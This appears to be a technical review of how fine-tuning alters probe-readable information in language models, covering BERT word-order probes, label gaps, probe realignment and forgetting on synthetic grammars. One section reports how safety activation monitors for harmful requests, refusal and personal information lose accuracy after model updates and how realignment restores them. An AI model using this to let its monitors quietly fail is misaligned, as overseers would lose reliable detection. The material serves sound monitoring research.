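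Word order matters much less for SST-2 and QQP. Pham and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on these tasks kept 84 and 83 percent of their correct predictions when the words of one sentence were shuffled. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reports that even fine-tuning on shuffled text lowers accuracy on QQP only slightly, while CoLA and RTE depend on word order much more. So a model needs little information about word order to learn SST-2 or QQP. It could plausibly lose this information during fine-tuning, but it might equally well keep it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

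### The amount of fine-tuning

RTE fits this account, since it depends on word order and fine-tuning on it hardly changed accuracy on bigram shift. But the RTE models were also trained the least. Based on the batch size and numbers of passes that Mosbach and colleagues report, their models received about 230 updates on RTE, 800 on CoLA, 2,100 on SST-2 and 8,200 on SQuAD. Comparisons between these tasks are therefore confounded by the amount of training.

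Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all of a task's data or on samples of 7,000, 2,500 and 1,000 examples. They trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and kept the version that did best on validation data. Before fine-tuning, a linear probe on layer 12 scored 83.23 percent on bigram shift. The table shows the change after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Fine-tuned on | Full size | All data | 7,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 |
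|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 8,500 | +6.22 | +6.09 | +5.56 | +4.85 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | −5.77 | −4.87 | −3.40 | −3.20 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | −19.52 | −8.84 | −6.44 | −3.14 |
| QQP | 364,000 | −29.12 | −5.70 | −1.81 | −3.00 |
| MRPC | 3,600 | −3.87 | – | −3.45 | −2.31 |

After fine-tuning on all of QQP, the probe scored 54.11 percent, barely better than guessing. After fine-tuning on only 7,000 examples, it scored 77.53 percent. The lower layers don't make up for the loss, at least among the four layers reported (2, 7, 11 and 12). The best of these after full QQP training was layer 7, at 63.30 percent.

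QQP and MRPC are the most informative pair to compare because both tasks involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing. With 2,500 examples each, probing accuracy for word order drops slightly more after fine-tuning on MRPC, although results from the full datasets might suggest that QQP destroys this knowledge and MRPC mostly spares it. This supports the suspicion that dataset size explains much of the difference between tasks that Durrani and colleagues found. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) still describes the effects of fine-tuning as task-dependent, but some of that variation is probably due to the amount of training.

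A larger dataset provides both more varied examples and more updates. To separate these effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained models on all of QQP or MNLI for one epoch and on the smaller samples for the same number of updates, which takes about 52 passes through 7,000 QQP examples. The gap in probing accuracy nearly closed. On bigram shift at layer 12, the models trained on the smaller samples came within 2 points of the full-data models, and the difference was 0.1 points for QQP with 7,000 examples. So the variety of examples explains very little of the loss. The number of epochs had a large effect for QQP, where the probe scored 73.25 percent after one epoch and 54.11 percent in the five-epoch experiment.

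Mehrafarin and colleagues also conclude that the task has less influence when the datasets are equally large, but in their results it still seems to have a lot. With 7,000 examples, CoLA and MNLI differ by almost 15 points. The loss is 17.4 points after one epoch of MNLI and only 10.0 after one epoch of QQP, although the two involve similar numbers of examples. After five epochs of SST-2, which is about 335,000 examples and not much less than one epoch of QQP, the loss is 5.8 points. This last comparison is rough because the best version of the SST-2 model may come from an earlier epoch, but the differences are too large to ignore.

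They are also larger than the likely noise. The researchers could not repeat every experiment, but they ran several randomly chosen ones with three seeds, and the accuracies stayed within about 1 point. Chance could easily explain the difference between training on 1,000 and 2,500 QQP examples, but not the collapse after training on all of QQP.

CoLA is the exception to the pattern, since 1,000 examples produced 78 percent of the full gain. A thousand labelled sentences can hardly teach a model English word order, but they could teach it to use what it already knows to judge whether a sentence is acceptable, or to collect that knowledge in the CLS vector. The result therefore fits both of the explanations above. The paper doesn't report how the probes pooled the token vectors, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

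If a gain disappears with mean pooling, the model probably had the information before fine-tuning. A loss that disappears with shorter training is harder to interpret, because the longer training may still have destroyed the information. The training-length experiment therefore undermines conclusions about which tasks need linguistic knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model trained on QQP forgot word order or encoded it differently. Longer training also allows more drift from noise, an effect that experiments on known grammars can isolate.

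### What a count of updates leaves out

Later research suggests that the number of updates stands in for something else. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) found that forgetting grows with the number of updates but depends mainly on how well the model has learned the new data. Stopping early therefore reduces forgetting only at the cost of learning less. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a limit on how much a model can forget in one update, whose leading term is proportional to

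η√L

where η is the learning rate and L is the loss on the current batch. The reasoning is that an update moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, and the gradient is small when the loss is small. An update on examples that the model already handles well can therefore do little damage. In *RL's Razor* (2025), the updates that most changed a model's outputs on the new task also tended to be the ones that most harmed an old one.

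These papers measure forgetting from models' outputs, so their results may not apply to probing accuracy. Still, they are a reason for caution in comparing studies by the number of updates alone. Mehrafarin and colleagues used a learning rate 2.5 times that of Mosbach and colleagues, which could make their losses in probing accuracy larger even with equally long training.

The same amount of training also affects different properties differently. *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* (2024) tracked probing accuracy on all ten of Conneau and colleagues' tasks while BERT was trained to produce similar vectors for similar sentences. Accuracy on bigram shift and coordination inversion fell throughout training, while accuracy on odd man out and verb tense went up and down. All of these scores come from the same training run, so the length of training can't explain why the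 tasks differed.

### Can more fine-tuning undo the change?

Mehrafarin and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on several tasks in a row. In one experiment they alternated between two tasks, for instance training on SST-2, then CoLA, then SST-2 again. After each stage, the probing results resembled those of a model fine-tuned only on the latest task. Training on CoLA raised bigram-shift accuracy after SST-2 had lowered it, and further training on SST-2 removed the gain.

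When the researchers did the same with QQP and MRPC, probing accuracy stayed near the level that QQP had produced, even when MRPC, which has about a hundredth as many examples, came last. They conclude that a change is recoverable if the next task has a comparable amount of data.

"Recoverable" is ambiguous here. The information may have survived fine-tuning on SST-2 in a form that the probe couldn't read until the model was fine-tuned on CoLA. Or SST-2 may have erased some of it, and the model may have relearned it from CoLA, whose labels depend heavily on word order. Since CoLA also raises the score of a fresh BERT, a high final score is consistent with both explanations. The failure to recover after QQP is just as hard to interpret, because training on MRPC does little to encourage a model to restore word order and involves few updates. The speed of relearning would be more informative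 than the final score if the comparison included a model that never had the information.

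## Measurements of how the representation space moves

Experiments that vary the training set-up can show what makes probing accuracy change, but not what happens to the vectors. Some researchers have therefore mapped where the examples of each label lie before and after fine-tuning. Others have applied probes trained on the original model to the fine-tuned one and looked for a transformation that makes the probes work again.

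### Clusters and gaps

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, describe the arrangement of labelled vectors with a clustering procedure instead of inferring it from a classifier's accuracy:

1. Treat every labelled example as a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two closest clusters that have the same label.
3. Merge them, unless the convex hull of the merged cluster would overlap that of a cluster with a different label. (In two dimensions, the convex hull is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points.)
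4. Repeat until no more clusters can merge.

A flat boundary can divide any two labels if one cluster per label remains. If more clusters remain, at least one label lies in several separate regions, and flat boundaries are not enough. For 17 parts of speech, four of the five models tested ended up with 17 clusters, but RoBERTa-large ended up with 1,487.

The gap between two clusters is the width of the widest empty strip that a flat boundary between them can run through. This is twice the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. With n labels there are n(n − 1)/2 gaps, and the list of them is the distance vector. The correlation between two distance vectors measures how similarly two representations arrange the labels. Rotating or shifting the whole space doesn't change the gaps, and stretching it evenly doesn't change the correlation.

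Most classification errors involve labels with small gaps. Zhou and Srikumar divided the range of gaps into three equal intervals, and on each of five tasks, at least 93 percent of the best classifier's errors were confusions between labels from the lowest interval. Label frequency may explain part of this. A label with many examples tends to have a larger convex hull, and so smaller gaps, and it also gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. Comparing the same examples before and after fine-tuning removes this problem.

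### Fine-tuning that shrinks the gaps

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) makes this comparison. One property it probes for is preposition function, which has 40 labels for what a preposition expresses, such as a time in "at noon". The researchers fine-tuned BERT on preposition function, on the closely related task of preposition role, or on part of speech. They then probed the last layer for preposition function with new two-layer neural networks. In the table, a label's gap is its distance from the nearest other label.

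| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy on preposition function | Labels whose gap grew | Labels whose gap shrank | Average change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.75% | – | – | – |
| Preposition function | 89.58% | 40 | 0 | +5.29 |
| Preposition role | 88.53% | 27 | 13 | +1.02 |
| Part of speech | 83.24% | 0 | 40 | −1.68 |

Zhou and Srikumar chose part-of-speech tagging because they expected it to interfere with the preposition function task. A tagger should give nearly all prepositions the same tag, so training pulls their representations together, but predicting a preposition's function requires the model to keep them apart.

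The accuracies alone are weak evidence because the test set has only 457 items. The gain from training on preposition role is about four items and could easily be due to chance. The loss from training on part of speech is about 21 items, or roughly two standard errors if the two test samples were independent. The gaps make the loss more convincing, since all 40 shrank and the researchers had predicted the direction. Part of speech had about four times as many training examples as preposition role, so the amount of training may explain some of the difference between the two models.

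After training on part of speech, the 40 labels were still linearly separable, but this is weak evidence that the model kept all its information about prepositions. On average, two labels together have only about 200 of the 4,282 training examples. With 768 numbers per vector, a flat boundary could nearly always divide so few examples, even if the labels were random. In the smallest BERT, which has only 128 numbers per vector, the same examples formed 402 clusters before fine-tuning.

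Zhou and Srikumar conclude that fine-tuning injects or removes information by adjusting the distances between labels. But smaller distances can lower probing accuracy without removing any information, because they make it harder to learn a good boundary from a limited number of examples.

Suppose that one coordinate is +m or −m depending on the label, and that the other 767 coordinates are unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first coordinate always gives the right answer, so the best linear probe is perfect for any m above zero. Now take a simple probe that weights each coordinate by its average product with the label over n training examples. The first weight is m, and each of the others is a chance value of around 1/√n in size. Together, these chance weights add an error with a standard deviation of about √(767/n) to the probe's score, so

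accuracy ≈ Φ(m² / √(767/n))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 200 training examples, accuracy is 98 percent for m = 2 and 70 percent for m = 1. With 10,000 examples, it is above 99.9 percent even for m = 1. Halving the gap thus costs 28 points when labels are scarce and almost nothing when they are plentiful. A researcher who suspects this explanation can test it by giving the probe more labelled examples.

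Gaps also depend on the scale of the vectors. If fine-tuning halved every vector, all the gaps would halve too, though the labels would be no harder to tell apart. BERT normalizes its vectors at the end of each layer, so uniform shrinkage is unlikely, but dividing each gap by the spread of the examples around it would still be better.

### Training and test examples drift apart

A probe fits its boundary to the training examples, so it can fail if the test examples lie elsewhere in the representation space. Zhou and Srikumar computed separate distance vectors for the training and test sets and found that fine-tuning made the vectors less alike. For preposition function in BERT, the correlation between them fell from 0.84 to 0.57 after fine-tuning on the same task. For part of speech, it fell from 0.97 to 0.70.

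Accuracy usually rose despite the divergence. The one exception was a smaller BERT on preposition function. Its correlation fell furthest, from 0.82 to 0.44, and its accuracy fell from 86.26 to 85.08 percent. That drop is about five test items, too few to establish that the divergence caused the loss.

These correlations come from models trained on the same examples as the probe, and it's not surprising that a model separates examples it was trained on more cleanly than new ones. This is less likely to explain the loss on preposition function after training on part of speech, because the two tasks use different collections of text. The finding is mainly a reason not to fine-tune a model and train a probe on the same sentences.

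### Realigning an old probe

DirectProbe ignores rotation, but a carried-over probe is highly sensitive to it. If such a probe fails, realignment can test whether the representation has merely moved. The experimenter runs the same unlabelled sentences through both models and fits an affine map that predicts each old vector h from the new vector h′:

h ≈ Bh′ + c

The old probe then takes the mapped vectors as input. An affine map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe on the new vectors, so if realignment restores accuracy, the property must still be linearly readable in the fine-tuned model. Retraining a probe can establish the same thing, but realignment uses no labels from after fine-tuning, so the probe cannot have learned the task again.

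Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested realignment on models whose training continued after the probes were fitted. The models appear to be small transformers with eight layers and 256-dimensional vectors, trained from scratch on templated stories. The probes predicted facts such as a character's name or a story's setting. Within 1,500 further training steps, their accuracy fell to near chance. An affine map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of vectors restored the original performance in all nine cases.

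Only three of the nine cases compare a model with a later version of itself. The other six compare models trained from different random starting points, and a probe would not be expected to transfer between these at all. Remarkably, an affine map connects even these pairs, but they are not examples of fine-tuning.

Dingeto also tried more restricted maps on three pairs of models, one of which was a model and its later version. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Nearly full recovery required a map that also stretched or skewed the space in about 16 to 64 dimensions. So training does more than rotate representations, though linear probes are invariant to any invertible affine map.

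In a separate experiment, Dingeto added a training objective that pulled each vector towards a version of it reconstructed from a text description. Retrained probes also lost accuracy, while the model's perplexity did not change. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone. The result rules out a simple affine movement, which would have left a well-fitted linear probe as accurate as before. But the probes were linear, so the information could still have been encoded nonlinearly. The steady perplexity shows only that the model could predict text equally well without keeping these facts linearly readable at that point.

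### Realignment in larger models

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found a similar pattern in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan used probes that detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. He fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights, and then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned models.

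After fine-tuning, the probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of the tests, compared with at most 3.3 percent after quantization, which stores a model's weights or activations less precisely. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, possibly in part because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the models to remove personal information from text. Probes for refusal were the least fragile.

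In 42 tests, retrained probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. Realignment also succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, where success meant regaining half of the lost AUC or reaching 0.70. That standard was lenient, but typical recoveries were much better. For personal information, the AUC was originally 0.855. Fine-tuning lowered it by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861.

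The map itself probably did not learn to detect these properties. Duan fitted a single map for each combination of model, update and layer, and used it for all four kinds of probe. Replacing the map with a random rotation, or fitting it to mismatched pairs of sentences, also made performance much worse than using no map.

Realignment can fail if the unlabelled sentences don't vary in the relevant property. For example, almost no sentence in ordinary text has two adjacent words swapped, so a map fitted to such text might not preserve the difference between normal and disturbed word order. The alignment sentences for bigram shift should therefore include some with swapped words.

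Retraining doesn't always restore a probe's score completely. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a carried-over probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714 after a model learned to write code through reinforcement learning. A retrained probe reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. As the paper points out, the difference between the two probes' scores doesn't separate rotation from missing information. The recovered half was due to a mismatch with the old probe, but the rest could come from missing information, smaller gaps, or an encoding this kind of probe can't read.

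### A large rotation can do little harm

By contrast, Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests worked without adjustment when carried over, despite rotations of 17 to 35 degrees. Simple geometry makes this less surprising.

Suppose that the harmful and harmless requests form two round clouds, each with spread σ, whose centres are a distance d apart. A probe that reads along the line between the centres has a separation of d/σ. A probe that reads at an angle θ to that line finds the centres only d cos θ apart, while the spread is still σ. Its separation is therefore

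(d/σ) × cos θ

and its AUC is Φ(separation/√2). The cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87, so a rotation of that size removes 13 percent of the separation. If the AUC was 0.93 for a perfectly aligned probe, it falls to 0.90. A rotation of 60 degrees would lower it to 0.77, and only at 90 degrees would the probe be guessing.

On the four models fine-tuned on a reasoning model's output, Tsatsos estimates that the carried-over probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation available to a retrained probe, more than the 82 to 86 percent that the angles predicted. The requests vary more in some directions than in others, and a rotation into directions along which they hardly vary reduces the separation less. But Tsatsos treats this result as exploratory, and on the instruction-tuned models the probes did better than predicted in some cases and worse in others.

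The angle is also weak evidence about harmfulness in particular. Tsatsos constructed 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a request begins with "How", and they rotated by similar amounts after this fine-tuning. Movement can look large even without any training, as the padding experiment in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* showed. In the early layers, most of the movement was a shift shared by all the examples, whether the added text was useful or meaningless.

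Using a carried-over probe instead of a retrained one can change whether performance appears to rise or fall after fine-tuning. For the version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on reasoning output, the AUC fell from 0.908 on the base model to 0.897 with the carried-over probe but rose to 0.930 with a retrained one, though neither difference from the base model is large enough to be sure of.

AUC is also unaffected by any shift that moves all scores up or down together, but accuracy can change because it depends on a fixed threshold. On a second test set, the carried-over probes wrongly flagged 38 to 68 percent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, up from 29 to 42 percent on the base models. Most linguistic probing studies report accuracy, so a probe carried over in the same way might seem to have failed when only its threshold needed adjusting.

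Neither harmfulness nor the properties that Duan and Dingeto probed are linguistic. Their results show that realignment and probe transfer are possible, but representations of word order or sentence structure might behave differently.

### Retrained probes as a measure of forgetting

Researchers studying continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in turn, developed the idea of measuring forgetting with retrained probes. In one experiment in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, an image network learned to distinguish five kinds of object and then five others. Its accuracy on the first five fell from about 85 to 64 percent, but a retrained probe on its last block of layers lost only 5.7 points. Most of the apparent forgetting came from a mismatch between the old output layer and the new representation.

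The same experiment shows why a similarity measure is a poor substitute for a probe. CKA is a similarity score between 0 and 1 that doesn't change when a representation is rotated or even stretched. In the second-to-last block, the CKA between the old and new representations was only 0.31, but the retrained probe lost just 1.1 points. The representation had changed greatly in ways that hardly mattered for the first task.

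*Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?* (2023) reports a similar result for a language model. Researchers fine-tuned BERT on one task after another, froze it, and trained a new linear output layer for each of five tasks. All five layers performed well. However, this would show that BERT remembered what it had learned from the earlier tasks only if these layers performed better than new output layers trained on a BERT that had never been fine-tuned on those tasks.

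Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, make this a general objection to small losses in probing accuracy. They divide the loss by what the network had gained from the task in the first place:

relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

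If a probe scores 70 percent before a network is trained on a task, 75 percent just after and 70.5 percent later on, the loss is only 4.5 points, but it is 90 percent of the gain. In a sequence of 19 image tasks, Hess and colleagues found that the representations lost nearly all their gains, except on the first few tasks. Even for those, a second network trained on the other tasks but not the one being probed reached almost the same probing accuracy, so the first network had apparently kept only what it could also have learned from the other tasks.

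Researchers can apply the same formula in a linguistic study by treating pre-training as the first task. For bigram shift, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, and Mehrafarin and colleagues' probe scored 83.23 percent on the original BERT, so pre-training added about 33 points of probing accuracy. Fine-tuning on SST-2 removed 17 percent of that gain, and fine-tuning on all of QQP removed 88 percent. The formula still measures only the information that the probe can extract.

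### A sequence of tests

Duan arranges the repairs for a failed probe by cost and stops at the first one that works. A similar sequence, with a larger probe at the end, can narrow down what happened to a linguistic property:

1. **Carry the old probe over.** If its accuracy holds, the property is still readable in much the same way as before. Adjusting the threshold first prevents a simple shift from looking like a failure.
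2. **Realign the vectors.** If accuracy returns, an affine map can account for the failure, and the property is still linearly readable.
3. **Retrain the probe.** If accuracy returns only now, the property is linearly readable, but the map did not recover it. The alignment sentences may have been unsuitable, or the model may encode the property in a new way.
4. **Enlarge the probe.** If a nonlinear probe is as accurate as a nonlinear probe was before fine-tuning, the information has survived in a form that a linear probe can't read.

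Someone repairing a safety monitor can reasonably stop at the first success. A researcher who also wants to detect gains should always retrain the probe, since a carried-over probe can miss an improvement. The last two steps also need enough labelled examples and equally well-tuned probes for both models. If accuracy is still low after the fourth step but keeps rising with more examples, smaller gaps are a more likely explanation than missing information. If it stays low regardless of the number of examples, a loss of information becomes more plausible, although an even more complex encoding is still possible.

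Few linguistic studies have gone through all four steps. The bigram shift probe used after fine-tuning on all of QQP had already been retrained, and its accuracy was near chance. Unless that probe was badly fitted, realignment could hardly improve on it, because a realigned probe is also linear. A larger probe on the same vectors would better test whether BERT had lost word-order information or had only stopped encoding it linearly.

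## Models trained on a known grammar

Nobody knows exactly what BERT learned about word order in pre-training, or how much of that knowledge the questions in QQP still draw on. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on a small invented language, because they then know every rule the model had to learn and can choose which rules the fine-tuning data leave out. Luo and colleagues did this and fine-tuned their models for up to 10 million steps. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output. Their representations of those rules lasted much longer, but eventually disappeared too.

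### A grammar with removable rules

The language comes from the Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. A sentence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with two others, further rules replace each of those with two more, and so on down to the words. Every symbol has the same number of alternative rules, called synonyms. No pair can come from more than one symbol, so each sentence has only one parse.

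Here is a tiny version with two levels of rules and two rules per symbol:

| Symbol | Kept rule | Deleted rule |
|---|---|---|
| P | A B | C A |
| Q | B C | A A |
| R | C B | B B |
| A | x y | z z |
| B | y x | x z |
| C | y y | z y |

Starting from P, the kept rules produce A B and then "x y y x". If A uses its other rule instead, the result is "z z y x", which has the same structure above the level of words. Suppose a model is given "z z y" and predicts the rest of the sentence on the assumption that it follows the kept rules. If the model identifies "z z" as an A, it can determine that the second half is a B and that the last word is x. If it doesn't, the second half could also be a C, which would make the last word y.

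The main grammar in the experiments has four levels of rules, with 24 symbols at each level and six rules per symbol. It allows about 11 trillion sentences of 16 words each. Luo and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next word on about 128 million of them, so the model could not have memorized the language. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on sentences from the reduced grammar, which allows only one in 32,768 of the original sentences. The deleted rules never occurred in this further training, but they were not explicitly penalized.

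### Measuring output and representations separately

To measure output, the researchers had the model generate sentences, parsed them with the full grammar, and counted how often the sentences used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, the rate was about half.

To measure representations, they took a sentence built from kept rules, such as "x y y x", and replaced one rule with a deleted synonym, giving "z z y x". They recorded the model's final vector at the second-to-last word, where it predicts the last one, and standardized each coordinate. The similarity of the two vectors is

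q = average of (1/d) × h(original) · h(swapped)

where d is the number of coordinates, 512 in this model. If the model represents the two synonyms identically, q is 1. For comparison, the researchers also replaced the symbol itself, for instance A with B, which gives the value of q to expect when the model treats two phrases as different. Cagnetta and colleagues had already found that deep networks trained on such grammars learn representations that hardly change when one synonym replaces another, so a q close to 1 before fine-tuning is no surprise.

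At each stage of fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues retrained a linear probe, a logistic regression that predicts a symbol from the model's vectors. Unusually, they trained it only on sentences with kept rules, then tested it on sentences in which the symbol used a deleted rule. The probe can succeed only if the model encodes "z z" in much the same way as "x y".

Finally, they measured how well the model predicted the last word of three kinds of sentence:

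- Kept: every symbol uses a kept rule, as in "x y y x".
- Deleted: every symbol uses a deleted rule, as in "z y z z".
- Deleted in context: the rules that lead to the last word are kept and all the others are deleted, as in "z z y x".

The third kind tests whether the model can interpret a deleted rule without having to produce one.

### Fast suppression and slow loss

The deleted rules disappeared from the model's output quickly, starting at the bottom level. Rules at the top took about five times as long, probably because they affect individual words less. Given the left word of a pair, the full grammar allows about six right words, each with a probability of about one sixth. The reduced grammar allows about three, so each of these probabilities must change by about one sixth. A higher rule influences the next word only through several further choices, so deleting it changes the probabilities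 less. The researchers estimate that the signal weakens by a factor of √3 with each level up.

That estimate assumes the model adapts using fixed features, which strictly makes sense only for the bottom level. When the researchers trained a linearized copy of the model, whose features cannot change, it began to suppress the bottom rules on time but was slower with the others. So the real model's features seem to have changed during this phase, though synonyms still looked alike.

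After the suppression, q stayed close to 1, and the model predicted the last word of deleted-in-context sentences about as well as the reduced grammar allows. The value of q began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training, at similar times for all three levels measured. The model's predictions for the deleted-in-context sentences got worse over the same period, which is good evidence that the change in the vectors affected its predictions.

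The effect eventually appeared in the model's output again. Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sentence, often containing deleted rules, and had it write the rest. After the early suppression, it usually wrote a second half that used kept rules and fitted the first. Much later, it often wrote second halves that could not be combined with the first under any rule, almost only when the first half contained deleted rules. For most of the run, then, someone who checked only whether the model's output used the deleted rules would have wrongly concluded that it no longer knew them.

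The relearning results were similar. In an experiment with one seed, the researchers retrained the fine-tuned model on the full grammar and compared it with a model starting from random weights. Between the two phases, the fine-tuned model relearned the upper three levels faster than the new model learned them. After the representations had decayed, it kept an advantage only at the top level. But relearning had already begun to slow while the linear probe was still nearly perfect, because longer fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less probable, and the model needed more steps to reverse this. Slow relearning alone therefore does not prove that a representation has decayed.

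### Accumulated noise as the cause

The representations decayed even though nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted them, which Luo and colleagues attribute to noise. Every batch contains different sentences, so the updates keep moving the weights even after the model has learned the reduced grammar. Later updates correct any movement that harms the kept rules, but nothing corrects movement that harms only the deleted ones. This agrees with *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, in which Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) found that a simple two-layer network's representations of frequently presented inputs drifted more slowly.

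The noise explanation makes a prediction about the learning rate η. The training algorithm, Adam, rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly η per step. If t steps all go in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of ηt. If the directions are random, the steps partly cancel and the typical distance is only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

- D/η for a steady push
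- (D/η)² for accumulated noise

Tripling the learning rate should make suppression three times as fast and the decay of the representations nine times as fast. Experiments at learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003 matched both predictions. Suppression depended on the number of steps times the learning rate, and decay depended on the number of steps times the square of the learning rate. Late in training, the weights' distance from their pre-trained values also grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

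The inverse-square law alone would not establish a random walk, because noise can also push a network steadily in one direction at a speed proportional to η², which leads to the same law, as Li, Wang and Arora (2021) show in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. But the distance would then grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the square-root growth favours a random walk. The exponent can also differ. In *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, Pashakhanloo (2025) derives drift rates proportional to η² or η³, depending on whether the noise along the set of equally good solutions vanishes once the network reaches that set. Both analyses cover simpler learning rules than Adam, so their exponents may not apply to it.

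Three interventions provide more direct evidence:

- **Bounded suppression.** The researchers changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong word once the model considered it about 3,000 times less likely than its top choice. This removed the pressure to keep suppressing words that were already very unlikely. The rate of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed just as before.
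- **A pull towards the pre-trained weights.** At every step, each weight moved a small fraction of the way back to its original value. With a strong enough pull, the linear probe stayed nearly perfect for the whole run, while the model still stopped generating deleted rules.
- **Weight decay.** This common technique pulls the weights towards zero, and so away from their pre-trained values. When it was strong enough to act before the noise did, the representations decayed sooner.

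The second result shows that the model could adapt to the new data without losing its old representations, so the loss was a side effect of long training. This is particularly relevant to probing because researchers often suggest instead that a model forgets linguistic information to make room for a new task.

*Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) uses "drift" only for changes that leave performance on a task unaffected. By that definition, the model's representations of the kept rules drifted, but it forgot the deleted rules.

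### Forgetting French

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural language. They pre-trained a transformer with about 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped generating French well before step 100.

To test its representations, they compared the vector of a normal French sentence with the vector of the same sentence with all but its first and last words shuffled. The more similar the two vectors, the less the model distinguishes normal French from shuffled French. The similarity began to rise rapidly only after about 100 steps. Until then, a French context helped the model predict the next sentence as much as an English context did. By the end, the French context helped about as little as it would help a model that had never seen French.

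Relearning slowed at the same point. After 100 steps of English-only training, the model recovered its French almost immediately once it was trained on bilingual text again. After 1,000 steps, it needed almost as much training to relearn French as a model that had learned only English needed to learn it for the first time. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned on French alone and when they paired English with Turkish, whose syntax is very different.

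This is strong evidence of real loss in natural language, and the loss took surprisingly little training. A hundred steps is about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the number used in pre-training. However, the evidence comes from a similarity measure, and a linear probe can separate two vectors that point in nearly the same direction if they differ consistently enough. A probe's accuracy on word order might therefore have declined later or less.

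The cause is also less certain than in the grammar experiments. The researchers tested the effect of the learning rate only on the grammar. A small model still has a lot to learn about English, so the updates that improved its English might have overwritten its French before much noise accumulated. Weight decay is an unlikely cause, because the pattern was similar without it.

In two larger models, the versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the two phases were separate only in some cases. These models were fine-tuned on Python code that always used the same style of indentation or text formatting.

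### Planted skills and facts

Other researchers have planted skills, facts or, in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), individual features instead of grammar rules. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers to count letters in strings from a grammar. The models mostly learned to count the letter a, and the researchers then fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so a model could succeed by counting the a's and adding one.

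Many of the fine-tuned models could no longer give the number of a's, but retrained linear probes could usually still read it from the models' intermediate layers. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old skill. The probes did worse only when the learning rate was higher and the model had rarely counted b's in pre-training. Some of this persistence is expected, because a model that counts the a's and adds one still needs the number of a's.

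A second experiment avoids this problem. Jain and colleagues trained models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. Probes could still detect twists, especially after fine-tuning at the lower learning rate. One fine-tuned model included twists in 12 percent of its stories, the same rate as a model pre-trained on stories without twists. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the rate was 56 percent for the fine-tuned model and 31 percent for the other.

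In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented biographies of 100,000 people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then moved on to 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. To check whether the model still had the facts, the researchers retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent, and to 96 percent when they did this at the end of the run. This design rules out relearning, because the model cannot learn one person's birthday from questions about another.

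Both studies conclude that fine-tuning mostly hides knowledge instead of removing it, perhaps partly because they used low learning rates. If the inverse-square law applied to these models, the 10,000 steps that Jain and colleagues ran at 0.00001, the higher of their two rates, would produce no more drift than 100 steps at the standard rate in the main grammar experiments. The 62,500 steps that Zheng and colleagues ran would produce about as much drift as 160. This comparison is rough because models differ in how much drift they can withstand, but neither study gives much reason to expect knowledge to survive indefinitely.

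### What the model lost

On the grammar, q and the linear probe both measure whether the model encodes a deleted rule in the same way as its kept synonyms, so the loss they show is a loss of that shared encoding. Both scores would fall if "z z" acquired a distinctive representation, even though a probe trained on examples of "z z" might still learn to label it as an A. The words may well remain recoverable, as the injectivity results for left-to-right models suggest.

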